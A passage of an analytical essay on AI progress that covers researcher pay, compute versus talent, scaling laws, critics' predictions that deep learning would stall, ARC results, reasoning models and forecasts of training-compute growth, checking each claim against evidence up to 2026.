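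Pay at the top has risen accordingly. OpenAI, then a nonprofit, paid one researcher over $1.9 million in 2016, according to MIT Technology Review's *AI experts’ salaries are topping $1 million*. In July 2025 Meta was reportedly offering leading researchers signing bonuses of up to $100 million. *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里* (宁, 2026), a Chinese commentary, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, confirmed that Meta was making offers, and that Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the offers were real and quite cheap compared with the value the companies were creating. It also reports that Meta's spokesman denied that anyone had received a $100 million signing bonus and said the figure lumped together different kinds of pay. In China, the best-paid specialists earn about 20 million yuan ($2.8 million) a year, according to ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants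 in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026), though 华尔街见闻 reports a few packages above 100 million yuan.

These people are scarce partly because compute is scarce. Employers most value experience running training on 10,000 or more chips, which nobody can get at a university or a small company. A recruiter quoted by ChinaTechNews estimates that only about a dozen Chinese companies can still afford to spend heavily on pretraining. Each does a few such runs and puts a few people in charge of them, so more graduates would not quickly produce more candidates with this experience.

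### What very high pay shows

Such salaries are at least as consistent with employers highly valuing people who can direct expensive compute as with a shortage of talent now limiting progress.

Making training runs 1% more efficient is worth about $100 million a year to a laboratory that spends $10 billion a year on compute, but only $1 million to one that spends $100 million. Recruiters reason in a similar way. According to Wallstreetcn, a single full-scale experiment can cost tens of millions of yuan or even over 100 million, so choosing the wrong method can waste far more than several researchers earn. Ning compares the high salaries to insurance against such losses.

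A better test of which input matters more at the margin is how a laboratory divides its whole budget. Suppose it spends $10 billion on compute and $1 billion on researchers, and has chosen these amounts well. The last dollar spent on each should then produce about the same amount of progress, since otherwise the laboratory could gain by moving money from one to the other. A 1% increase in compute costs $100 million and a 1% increase in research staff costs $10 million, so the extra compute should produce about ten times as much progress. The elasticity of progress with respect to each input is therefore proportional to that input's share of spending, however much each researcher earns.

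In 2016, OpenAI spent over $7 million of its $11 million in spending on staff, or about 64%. Whitfill and Wu found that leading developers have since shifted their spending heavily towards compute. Measured by share of spending, researchers now matter less relative to compute than in 2016, even though each one costs far more.

The test fails if money cannot buy more of an input. A laboratory that would hire twice as many top researchers at current salaries, but can't find them, will spend less on them than their importance warrants. There is some evidence of this. 凤凰网's *硅谷AI抢人大战，光砸钱已经不够用了* (2026) describes how Cursor, a maker of programming tools, holds daily meetings about winning over a single candidate and once bought a candidate an unusual stringed instrument. The company's head of recruitment assumes that only 50 people in the world can do a given job well. When so few people qualify,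 talent may be a bottleneck for the company, though not necessarily for the field.

Much of the competition for experts moves the same people between companies. By one count, Meta hired 778 research scientists in a year and lost 785. 宁 argues that employers base their offers on how much they would lose if a rival hired the person. A company can gain an advantage from such hiring, but paying more for the same few hundred people doesn't by itself add to the total amount of talent or produce more research. The field may still gain something, because people bring methods with them. 华尔街见闻 credits Zhou Chang, who moved from Alibaba to ByteDance in 2024, with helping ByteDance catch up quickly in models that handle images and video.

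### When AI writes the code

As of December 2026, AI writes most of the code at the leading laboratories, so they depend less on people's programming skill, which was part of what the old headcounts measured. Element AI searched in 2018 for people who could program in Python or use neural-network software libraries, and Tencent's total seems to have included people with only basic software skills. A laboratory that needed ten engineers to test a researcher's ideas may now need far fewer.

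People still have to decide which experiments are worth the compute and whether to believe the results. If other inputs are poor substitutes for this work, it limits output, so automating coding could make it more of a bottleneck. One of the main disagreements about automated research is now how much of this work AI can also take over.

Pay in China does not so far suggest that AI has made junior researchers less valuable. 华尔街见闻 reports that doctoral interns working on core AI projects at ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba can earn 5,000 to 6,000 yuan a day. Two years earlier, the average doctoral intern earned about 10,000 yuan a month. Interns may be worth more because AI tools let them get more done, or the companies may have more money to spend on outbidding one another. Of the headcounts from 2017 and 2018, Tencent's "fewer than 1,000" best describes who is scarce now, though it was among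 the least well explained.

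## The prediction that deep learning would stall without new ideas

Between 2017 and 2019, some of the field's best-known researchers argued that more experts, data and computing power would not be enough because deep learning itself was nearing its limits. During the same period, other researchers published evidence that larger networks kept improving in a regular way.

### What the critics said would not work

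The most quoted remark came in 2017 from Geoffrey Hinton, one of the creators of AlexNet. He told the news site Axios that he was now "deeply suspicious" of backpropagation, and that his view was "throw it all away and start again" (quoted in Slashdot's *Artificial Intelligence Pioneer Says We Need To Start Over*). Backpropagation traces a network's error backwards through its layers to work out how to adjust each parameter. Hinton had co-written a famous 1986 paper on it, and nearly all deep learning relied on it. Other scientists at the conference he was attending expected it to keep a core role. Soon afterwards, MIT Technology Review (2017) made the related point that just about every advance in AI depended on one breakthrough from three decades earlier.

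Hinton gave no date and didn't say which advances would not happen unless researchers started again. His main worry was that backpropagation depended on labelled data. In 2026, developers still train the leading models with backpropagation, but mostly on unlabelled text. If he meant that progress required replacing backpropagation, the prediction failed.

In *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018), Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, wrote that deep learning "may well be approaching a wall" and listed ten limits. He thought it would need help from other techniques to reach artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with human-like flexibility on unfamiliar problems.

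Marcus traced many of the limits to a single weakness. Networks did well on cases like their training examples and badly on cases outside that range. He had demonstrated this in 1997 with small networks that had to copy binary numbers. After training only on even numbers, they could copy some new even numbers but turned 15 into 14. Even numbers end in 0 in binary, so the networks had never needed to produce a 1 in the last place.

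He also considered training without labels, such as having a network predict the next frame of a video. He thought this was useful but saw "no advance there towards open-ended inference, interpretability or debuggability". That claim is the most testable in the paper, because OpenAI soon trained GPT-2 and GPT-3 in much the same way on text. Marcus preferred to combine networks with symbolic AI, which applies explicit rules to symbols, as algebra does.

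In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the Google researcher François Chollet argued that the field was wrong to measure intelligence by skill at individual tasks. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its prior knowledge and experience. He thought high skill at one task was weak evidence of intelligence, because developers could achieve it with unlimited training data. OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2 had trained on 45,000 years of play and beaten top players. But it could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and within days players who weren't champions found reliable ways to beat it.

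Chollet compared deep networks to a lookup table that returns the stored answer for the most similar past case. In this comparison, more data fills in the table but doesn't help with anything really new. He allowed that future methods derived from deep learning might do better. As a test, he published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles that, as far as he knew, no existing machine-learning technique could approach.

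In a July 2019 talk reported by VentureBeat (2019), Jérôme Pesenti, who ran AI at Facebook, said that companies like Facebook and Google were already reaching the most compute they could afford for one experiment. The compute used for the leading systems had been growing tenfold a year, a rate he called impossible to sustain. VentureBeat reported that he wanted more innovation in software and better-optimized hardware. He expected growth in compute to slow, but he said that more compute still brought gains and would keep doing so, only more slowly.

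### Sutton's lesson and Brooks's reply

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, took the opposite view in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argued that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that exploit computation had beaten methods that build in human knowledge, for example in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers tend to plan as if computing power were fixed, in which case building in what they know is one of the few ways to improve a program. This does help for a while. But computing keeps getting cheaper, and in slightly more time than a typical project takes, a simpler method that can use the extra power overtakes the one built on human knowledge.

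Sutton named search and learning as two methods that seemed to keep improving with more computation. Both are human ideas, so his claim was about which human ideas last, not that AI could do without them.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks answered Sutton within about a week in *A Better Lesson*, acknowledging that Sutton had many good examples but disputing what they showed. According to *The Wrong Classroom* (2019), he objected that search and learning had succeeded only because people made good design choices. According to TechTalks' *The real “Bitter Lesson” of artificial intelligence* (2022), one of his examples was the convolutional network, the type used in AlexNet. Its design builds in the fact that an object remains the same object when it moves across a picture.

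Later work on images supports both Brooks's claim that AlexNet needed built-in human knowledge in 2012 and Sutton's claim that such knowledge would not be needed for long. In 2020 Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google trained a transformer with very little built-in knowledge of images. It did worse than convolutional networks after training on ImageNet's roughly one million images, but better after training on the 300 million that Sun and colleagues had used. Human knowledge had been substituting for data, and it became less useful once data was plentiful.

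### What the scaling laws measured

A month before Marcus's paper, a team at Baidu had published evidence about how improvement depends on scale. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, used about 50 years' worth of chip time to train networks for translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition on larger and larger datasets. In all four areas the error followed a power law:

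error = a × m^b

Here m is the number of training examples, and a and b are constants fitted to the results. The exponent b is negative, and the further it is below zero, the faster the error falls as m grows. Theory had suggested −0.5 or −1, but the exponents for real tasks were usually between −0.07 and −0.35. For translation it was about −0.128, so doubling the data multiplied the error by 2^(−0.128), a reduction of about 8.5%. Halving the error would take about 225 times as much data, compared with 4 times if b were −0.5.

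Better network designs lowered a but left the exponent b unchanged, so a given improvement in design had the same effect as multiplying the data by a fixed amount, whatever the size of the dataset. With translation's exponent, a design that cuts the error by 10% has the same effect as about 2.3 times as much data. Hestness and colleagues wrote that advances in design often depend on "unreliable epiphany", and thought that increasing data and computing power gave developers more control over progress.

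Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found similar laws for transformers, including one for compute. With enough data and a model of the best size for the budget, the loss was:

loss = (3.1 × 10^8 / C)^0.050

C is training compute in petaflop/s-days, each of which is about 8.64 × 10^19 operations. One petaflop/s-day gives a loss of 2.66, ten give 2.37, which is 11% lower, and a thousand give 1.88. Going from one to a thousand raises the typical probability that the model assigns to the correct next token from 7% to 15%. Halving the loss would take 2^20, or about a million, times as much compute.

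The details of the network's shape hardly mattered. A model with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of the trend bending, though they noted that it would have to flatten eventually. Their largest model had only 1.5 billion parameters, so GPT-3, with 175 billion, was a severe test of whether it would continue. (Hoffmann and colleagues later corrected the advice about how large a model to train on a given budget.)

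A critic could accept all these results, because they show steeply diminishing returns and don't measure what a model with a lower loss can do.

### Gwern's scaling hypothesis

The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen linked loss to ability in a 2020 essay, *The Scaling Hypothesis*. The hypothesis is that neural networks given more data, compute and harder problems will generalize better and develop new abilities that nobody designed. The main evidence was GPT-3. Many people had expected its large increase in size to bring diminishing or even negative returns, and Gwern was among those surprised when it did not.

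An earlier draft, *Why Was Deep Learning a Surprise*, argued that neural network research had never lacked ideas. Researchers could not tell the good ideas from the bad without running many experiments that failed. Nobody would pay for those runs on supercomputers without a successful demonstration, which itself required the right techniques. Cheap graphics chips ended the impasse. Gwern cited residual networks, which let information skip past layers, as an idea that came too early. Researchers introduced them in the 1980s to no effect and reinvented them in 2015.

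If this is right, new ideas are partly a product of compute, which is a strong version of Brundage's point that faster hardware lets researchers find better algorithms sooner. The claim is hard to test because it depends on what someone who knew about backpropagation in 1975 could have done with the computers of the time.

Gwern returned to the subject in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, written in 2022 with notes added up to 2025. In 2022, Gwern wrote that the scaling curves had not flattened, and attributed deep learning's improvement almost entirely to hardware and better use of it. The good forecasts included that automated theorem proving might suddenly improve, and that "inner-monologue" techniques, in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering, would bring further gains. The most important mistake, according to Gwern's notes, was predicting that large companies would be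 too afraid of bad publicity to let the public use their models directly. The forecast that larger vision models would stop being fooled by deliberately altered images remained unproven in 2025.

### Marcus's ten limits in 2026

Marcus qualified nine of his ten headings with "thus far" or a similar phrase, so he was not claiming that deep learning would always have these limits. But he said that many of the same concerns still applied after five years of progress, and he used them to argue for a change of direction.

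| Limit in 2018 | One of Marcus's examples | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Needs a lot of data | People can learn a made-up word from one definition | Overcome for many new tasks, but still true of pretraining |
| Learns superficially and transfers poorly | An Atari player failed when the paddle's height changed | Largely overcome for text and code |
| Has no natural way to handle hierarchy | Clauses inside other clauses | Overcome in practice, without built-in grammar |
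| Struggles with open-ended inference | Whether a polyester shirt would make a salad | Overcome for questions like this |
| Is not transparent | Millions of parameters with no readable meaning | Still true |
| Makes poor use of prior knowledge | Networks learned about falling towers from pixels alone | Largely overcome, because models learn physics from text |
| Can't inherently tell causation from correlation | Children's height and vocabulary rise together | Too vague to score |
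| Assumes a stable world | Google Flu Trends missed the peak of the 2013 season | Partly true, though models can look up recent facts |
| Gives answers that can't be fully trusted | A network mistook a model turtle for a rifle | Still true |
| Is hard to engineer with | No guarantee that a system will work in new conditions | Still true |

GPT-3 had already weakened Marcus's first claim, that deep learning lacked a way to learn an abstraction from a verbal definition. In 2020, Brown and colleagues gave it definitions of made-up words and found that it could generally use the words correctly in sentences.

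Mathematics is a harder test of inference, since a new proof has to be right at every step. In July 2025 experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students, and wrote their proofs in ordinary language. That score was enough for a gold medal. AI systems have since proved results that professional mathematicians had left open, which makes it hard to describe such systems as weak at inference.

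Marcus could fairly reply that some of these systems rely on symbolic tools like those he wanted to combine with networks. AlphaProof, which Google DeepMind tried on the 2024 Olympiad problems, wrote its proofs in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step. Models also write and run programs when they need exact arithmetic. This partly supports his view, but the hybrid he had in mind put symbolic machinery inside the system to do the reasoning, whereas today's networks do the reasoning themselves and use symbolic tools to check proofs and do arithmetic.

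His warning about a wall is too vague to judge, because he gave no date and said only that deep learning "may well" be approaching one. His claim about training without labels was wrong about open-ended inference, because he underestimated how much a network could learn from predicting text, but it was right about interpretability and debuggability. More generally, limits on what models can do have weakened the most, and those that remain mostly concern whether people can understand and rely on the models.

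### Chollet's puzzles

An ARC puzzle shows about three pairs of coloured grids. In each pair, the same unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The rule might be to complete a symmetrical pattern, or to extend a line until it hits an obstacle and bounces off. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, getting every square right within three attempts. Chollet wrote 1,000 puzzles and kept 200 secret so that nobody could train on them.

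He expected a solution to come from program synthesis. Software would generate many short programs, keep the ones that reproduced the examples, and run the best three on the new grid.

For about five years, making language models larger barely improved their scores on ARC. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs competitions based on the puzzles, put GPT-3 at 0% in 2020 and OpenAI's GPT-4o at 5% in 2024. In December 2024 it reported that o3, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length, had scored 75.7%, and that a version using 172 times as much compute had scored 87.5%. By September 2026, according to *PotARCin* (2026), reasoning models were scoring close to the maximum on the original test.

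Chollet's claim about existing techniques therefore held for language models until late 2024. Whether the later scores refute his broader view of deep learning depends on how the models achieved them. *PotARCin* examines whether a model that solves a puzzle has learned the rule well enough to apply it to closely related cases. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) found that systems with similar accuracy differed more than a thousandfold in efficiency. That gap matters because Chollet measured intelligence by how efficiently a system learns a skill. But he was mainly concerned with efficient use of experience, and the gap comes from an analysis of cost.

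The Foundation has since released harder versions. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) gives 24% as the best score by a 2025 competition entry on the secret puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, which people find easy. Competition entries must run on limited hardware, so this score doesn't measure what the strongest models can do. The paper also warns that the tests may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle rather than general intelligence. Chollet had raised a similar possibility in 2019, when he called his claims about what an ARC solver could do "highly speculative" and said they might be completely wrong, especially if the puzzles had unintelligent shortcuts.

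### Whether reasoning models were a new idea

The jump in 2024 came from using reinforcement learning to train models to reason, and from giving them more computation when they answer. DeepSeek described a simple version of this training in its January 2025 paper on R1.

1. Developers start with a pretrained language model and a large set of problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems.
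2. The model makes several attempts at each problem, writing out its reasoning each time.
3. A program checks the final answers and gives each attempt a score.
4. Training makes the reasoning in the higher-scoring attempts more likely, and the process repeats.

This version, called R1-Zero, needed no human-written examples of good reasoning. Its score on the AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during training. When it answered each question 64 times and gave its most common answer, it scored 86.7%.

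That last step used extra computation only at answer time, which can help a lot when a system can recognize a correct answer. If a model solves a problem on 10% of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 succeeds is 1 − 0.9^20, or 88%. Without a way to check, the model has to rely on something like a majority vote, which helps only if the right answer comes up more often than any particular wrong one.

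The main evidence that this was a new idea comes from ARC. Developers greatly increased the scale of pretraining between GPT-3 and GPT-4o, and the score rose by five points. It then rose by about 70 points within a year of a change in method. Chollet wrote at the time that throwing more compute at GPT-4 would not have produced o3's results. A model that tries many lines of reasoning on a new problem also somewhat resembles the program search he had proposed, although it searches through sentences rather than programs. *larger language models may disappoint you* had predicted that larger models would not be "smart" in any way that GPT-3 was not, and would stay weak at abstract reasoning compared with their other abilities. If that prediction is only about making the same kind of model larger, the ARC results give it some support.

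Reasoning models can be seen as more scaling because very little in their recipe was new. AlphaGo had combined a neural network with reinforcement learning and search in 2016. Sutton had named search and learning as the two methods that improve with computation, and in 2022 Gwern had expected more from written-out reasoning. R1-Zero was still a transformer trained by backpropagation, with no built-in logic or innate concepts. When OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it reported that performance rose smoothly with more reinforcement learning and more time spent thinking. These methods also need a pretrained model that can solve some problems by chance, since otherwise there are no successful attempts to reinforce.

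The scaling reading is the better answer to Marcus, who wanted developers to supplement deep learning with a different kind of system. Developers instead got reasoning by training the same kind of network on a different task. But the scaling reading is a poor answer to Chollet, who said that the techniques of 2019 could not solve his puzzles, even with more training data. He was right, judging by the evidence from language models, and the field needed another method, even if researchers assembled it from familiar parts.

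Neither reading shows that deep learning would have stalled without the new method. Language models improved a great deal between 2020 and 2024 while their ARC scores barely rose. The strongest form of the prediction, that progress would stop unless someone replaced deep learning, was wrong. The weaker form, that progress would eventually stop without new ideas, can't be tested because researchers kept producing new ideas.

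### How much compute the new ideas saved

Researchers can estimate how much new ideas contributed by measuring algorithmic efficiency, or how little compute it takes to reach a fixed level of performance. In 2020, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI found that training an image recognition network to match AlexNet's accuracy took 44 times less compute in 2019 than in 2012, an improvement of about 1.7 times a year. They noted that hardware improving at the pace of Moore's law would have cut the cost by a factor of 11 over the same period.

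The estimates for language models are higher. Ho and colleagues' figure, a halving of the compute needed about every eight months, is equivalent to a 2.8-fold improvement a year. They also found that growth in compute had contributed more to performance than better algorithms had. Bengio and colleagues put the improvement at 2 to 6 times a year in the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*. Over five years, the low end of that range would cut the compute needed for a given level of performance by a factor of 32, and the high end by a factor of nearly 7,800.

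Part of the difficulty is that an idea can help more when a developer has more compute. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues started from an estimate that language-model training had become 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They trained small models with and without the period's main innovations, and found that these accounted for less than a tenfold gain. They estimated that innovations they had not tested added less than another tenfold. Most of the rest came from replacing LSTMs, an older design that reads words in sequence, with transformers. The advantage of transformers was small in small models and grew with scale.

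Hestness and colleagues had found in 2017 that better designs do not change the exponent, but Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer was an exception. Even a small difference in exponents can greatly change how much compute a design needs. Suppose an old design's loss is proportional to C^(−0.04) and a new one's to C^(−0.05), where C is compute, and the two losses are equal at one unit of compute. To match the new design's loss at compute C, the old one needs C^0.25 times as much compute, which is 10 times as much when C is 10,000 and 100 times when C is 100 million.

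A single yearly rate of algorithmic progress, such as a well-known 2020 forecast of AI timelines had to assume, therefore obscures how much the gains from algorithms and compute depend on each other. The transformer would have looked like a modest improvement if compute had stayed at its 2012 level, and the extra compute would have improved performance much less if researchers had kept using LSTMs. Some of the gain came from the combination of the two, and there is no neutral way to divide it between them.

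### A model that credits mainly hardware

Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, tried to divide the credit over a much longer period. They used the Cobb-Douglas function:

output = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

K is the stock of computing hardware, L is the number of people in relevant occupations, and A covers everything else. The value of α comes from income data rather than a fit to the history of AI. In standard economic theory, each input's share of income equals its elasticity. About 80% of the value produced by American research and development organizations went to employees' pay, which leaves 0.20 for α.

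This offers an explanation of why, in Douglas and Verstyuk's data, the numbers of AI papers and patents had doubled only every ten years while computing hardware had doubled about every two. In ten years hardware doubles five times, growing 32-fold, and 32^0.20 is 2. They concluded that Moore's law was the dominant factor in AI progress, although its role was "much more nuanced" than people usually assumed.

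In the model, hardware contributed most to the growth in output only because it grew so much faster than the number of people. Doubling the hardware raises output by 15%, while doubling the number of people raises it by 74%. Hardware is therefore not the bottleneck, and the conclusion is not a reason to buy more chips and hire fewer researchers.

The model is less convincing for recent AI. Papers and patents are weak measures of what AI can do. Douglas and Verstyuk's index of machine-learning benchmarks doubled every two and a half to three years, much faster than every ten years. They suggest this is partly because AI's share of all computing has grown, whereas the model holds it constant. Nvidia's revenue rose from the equivalent of 3% of American investment in computer equipment in 2010 to 18% in 2022.

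An α of 0.20 also fits a frontier laboratory poorly. By the same reasoning, the laboratory in the earlier example, which spends $10 billion on compute and $1 billion on researchers, would have an α of about 0.91. Doubling its compute would raise output by 88%, and doubling its researchers would raise it by 7%. Both values of α rely on the Cobb-Douglas assumption that compute and researchers are moderately good substitutes, and Whitfill and Wu's two estimates differed on that point.

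## Predictions of how long training compute could keep growing

It is much easier to count the hardware an AI system uses than to divide the credit for AI progress between hardware and ideas. In 2016 Brundage counted AlphaGo's hardware and argued that comparisons with earlier programs had to account for it. The version that beat the European champion ran on 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs. It won 77% of its games against a single-machine version with 48 CPUs and 8 GPUs.

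Those chips were used to choose moves during play. Two years later, OpenAI measured the compute used for training and found it growing so fast that forecasters began to argue about how long anyone could keep paying for the growth.

### What OpenAI counted

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, estimated the training compute of 15 well-known systems, starting with AlexNet in 2012. Where a paper described its network in enough detail, they counted the operations needed for one training example and multiplied by the number of examples and the number of passes through the data. Otherwise they multiplied the number of chips by their speed and the training time, and assumed the chips did useful work about a third of the time.

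AlexNet trained for five or six days on two chips, each capable of 0.00158 petaflop/s. At an estimated 33% utilization, that gives 2 × 0.00158 × 5.5 × 0.33, or roughly 0.006 petaflop/s-days. Counting the operations directly gave 0.0054. Amodei and Hernandez aimed only to be within a factor of two or three, which is accurate enough for a trend this steep. AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 successor to AlphaGo that learned entirely from games against itself, took about 1,860 petaflop/s-days, over 300,000 times as much as AlexNet.

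The best-fitting line had a doubling time of 3.5 months, which OpenAI later revised to 3.4. At the revised rate, compute grows about 11.5-fold a year. Doubling every two years, as in Moore's law, would have produced only a sevenfold increase over the whole period. OpenAI later added systems dating back to 1959 and found that their training compute had roughly followed Moore's law until about 2012.

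In one of OpenAI's worked examples, Google used 800 chips for 28 days to search for a good network design. That was 400 times as many chips as AlexNet used, running for five times as long, and each chip was about 2.7 times as fast. Together these made a 5,400-fold increase in compute, of which faster chips account for very little. OpenAI said the growth came mainly from researchers finding ways to use more chips in parallel and being willing to pay for them.

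OpenAI thought training compute had room to grow. The hardware used for the largest runs had probably cost less than $10 million to buy, while the world spent about $1 trillion a year on hardware. OpenAI expected cost and physics to end the trend eventually, but wrote that it would be "a mistake to be confident this trend won't continue in the short term". This is too vague to score, because it could have been a reasonable thing to say even if the trend had soon stopped.

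### Carey's arithmetic

In *Interpreting AI compute trends*, a guest post for AI Impacts, Carey (2018) calculated in four steps when the trend would become unaffordable.

1. **Growth in cost.** Compute for the largest experiment was growing tenfold about every year, while the price of computing fell tenfold every 4 to 12 years. Carey concluded that the cost of the largest experiment was rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years.
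2. **Starting cost.** AlphaGo Zero had cost about $10 million. At public rental prices its final training run would have cost $35 million, but Carey thought Google's own costs were about a tenth of that, and then allowed for earlier experiments.
3. **The most a company could spend.** Carey put this at $20 billion, roughly the annual research and development budget of Amazon or Google.
4. **The most a government could spend.** Carey put this at $200 billion, or 1% of American GDP, about the share that the United States had spent on the Manhattan Project.

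Going from $10 million to $20 billion is a 2,000-fold increase, or 3.3 factors of ten. That would take 3.7 to 4.6 years, though Carey gave about 3.5 to 4.5. Reaching $200 billion would take 5 to 6 years. If specialized chips made computing another thousand times cheaper, the trend could last another 3 or 4 years, or about ten years in total at most. After that, it could continue only if the economy grew about tenfold a year.

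In the first step, Carey mistakenly put the number of years per factor of ten (0.97) into a formula that needed the number of factors of ten per year (1.03). The correct range is 1.05 to 1.28 years, which lowers the private limit to between 3.5 and 4.2 years. The change is small compared with the uncertainty in the other assumptions.

Counting from July 2018, companies would have to fall behind the trend in 2022 or early 2023, and the US government by mid-2024. Carey described these as upper bounds, since the growth could stop sooner if AI research turned out to be less useful than people expected.

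### Garfinkel's pessimistic reading

Many people took OpenAI's figures as a reason to expect very capable AI sooner. Garfinkel, in *Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"*, another guest post for AI Impacts, revised in February 2019, argued that they could easily be a reason to expect it later. If people had underestimated how fast compute was growing, they had overestimated both how much progress each increase in compute produced and how long the growth could last.

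Suppose AI improved by 90 points on some scale over the period, entirely because of compute. Someone who assumed compute had followed Moore's law would think it had doubled about 2.8 times, so each doubling was worth 32 points. OpenAI's data show about 18 doublings, so each was worth only 5 points. While that trend continues, AI gains about 18 points a year. If compute growth slows to the Moore's law rate of half a doubling a year, AI gains 2.5 points a year.

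Garfinkel concluded that if compute was one of the main drivers of progress, and nothing major changed, people should expect progress to slow "pretty soon" and expect to be disappointed by how far AI had got by then. In other fields, observers usually treat rapidly rising inputs as bad news. People in the drug industry, for instance, worry that research spending has grown exponentially while the rate of new discoveries has stayed about the same.

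Garfinkel also considered an argument for more optimism. AI might be able to quickly learn most of what people do once its computing power passed some threshold, such as that of the human brain. Fast growth in computing power would then bring the threshold closer, even if each doubling before it achieved little. Garfinkel thought it would be very hard to make every step of that argument convincing. OpenAI's figures also covered only the best-funded projects, so they would be of little use for predicting progress if it depended more on the computing power available to a typical talented researcher.

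### Five more years, or ten

Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, was more optimistic. In mid-2018 he told a committee of the US House of Representatives that OpenAI expected the trend "to continue for the next 5 years" with hardware technologies that were already proven. Carey, who quoted the testimony, called this a bold prediction.

Compute that doubles every 3.5 months doubles about 17 times in five years, growing by a factor of about 145,000. If prices fell at the rates Carey assumed, an experiment that large would cost between $80 billion and $550 billion. Brockman's prediction therefore implied that someone would spend at least four times what Carey thought a company could afford, or that prices would fall much faster than Carey assumed.

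Other AI experts were even more optimistic. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019) surveyed randomly chosen attendees of three AI conferences in the summer of 2018 and received 164 complete responses. They showed respondents OpenAI's chart and asked how likely the trend was to continue for five years and for ten. The combined forecast put the chance of it lasting ten years at more than 75%.

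Ten years of the trend would multiply compute by about 20 billion. Even if prices fell tenfold every four years, one experiment would then cost about $660 trillion, several times the world's annual output. Carey's thousandfold improvement in chips would reduce this to $660 billion, still over three times the government limit. The chart may have made the trend look more sustainable than it was, because growth of 11.5-fold a year appears as a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Some respondents were also overconfident. Of the 157 whom Gruetzemacher and colleagues classed as experts, 41 gave a probability of 0% or 100% for at least one uncertain event in the next few years, such as the arrival of driverless cars.

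The survey also asked how much faster AI would progress if every researcher had unlimited compute. About 51% of respondents thought the rate would at least double. Gruetzemacher and colleagues rightly took this as evidence that compute mattered, but nearly half of respondents expected less than a doubling, so they can't have thought compute was a severe bottleneck for the field as a whole.

### Warnings after GPT-3

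In 2020, *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, by Neil Thompson of MIT and colleagues, argued that progress by existing methods was quickly becoming economically, technically and environmentally unsustainable. According to the theory they used, halving a model's error takes at least four times as much data and a model at least four times as large. Each example then takes at least four times as much compute to process, so the total compute rises at least 16-fold. In practice, the requirements were growing even faster. They concluded that continued progress would need much more efficient methods, whether within deep learning or outside it.

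Bergal made an argument similar to Carey's in a talk the same year, *Reasons you might think human-level AI is unlikely to happen soon*. Most of the growth in training compute since 2012 had come from higher spending. If spending alone had to sustain the 11.5-fold annual growth, it would rise from $10 million in 2018 to $200 billion in 2022. Bergal estimated that the computing a dollar could buy had recently grown 1.5- to 3-fold a year as companies designed chips for deep learning, still far below 11.5-fold. These gains would also end at some point, because specialized chips rearrange existing technology to suit one job, which can improve them only up to a limit.

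Bergal expected growth in compute to slow but was unsure whether AI progress would slow too, since better algorithms might compensate.

CSET published its own report called *AI and Compute* in 2022. It said that the growth rate OpenAI had found could not last long and that the slowdown might already have begun. The reasons were that training was expensive, AI chips were in limited supply, and very large models caused congestion between processors. The report considered it "almost certain" that developers could not overcome all three problems well enough to keep up the previous decade's growth.

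CSET concluded that if progress would depend more on algorithms and chip design, governments should concentrate on developing and attracting talented researchers instead of simply outspending rivals on compute. It also thought researchers would turn to more specialized systems. Its example was AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, which had made a major advance without record amounts of compute.

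### What the largest runs used

Brockman's forecast is the easiest to check because he specified a time period. Multiplying AlphaGo Zero's 1,860 petaflop/s-days by 145,000 gives about 2.3 × 10^28 operations by mid-2023. This understates his forecast, since the trend would already have raised the starting point by the time he spoke. The table compares that figure with estimates for later models.

| Model | Date | Training compute (operations) | How many times smaller than 2.3 × 10^28 |
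|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | October 2017 | 1.6 × 10^23 | 145,000 |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3 × 10^23 | 75,000 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2 × 10^25 | 1,100 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | 47 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | Nearly 10^27 | 23 |

The last two figures are less certain because developers publish little about their training runs. Epoch AI lists Grok 4, from Elon Musk's xAI, as the largest run it knows of. *AI Loops 101* (Parekh, 2026) relays a figure from the New York Times for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which would make its training run about twice as large as Grok 4's.

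Brockman's forecast was too high by a factor of about a thousand, and the largest known run of 2026 is still far below the size he expected for 2023. In *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs each month*, Jaeho Lee (2025) expected a Microsoft site in Wisconsin to be capable of over 225 such runs a month by the end of 2027. At that rate, the whole site would need about five months to do 2.3 × 10^28 operations, so a run of that size might be possible in 2028.

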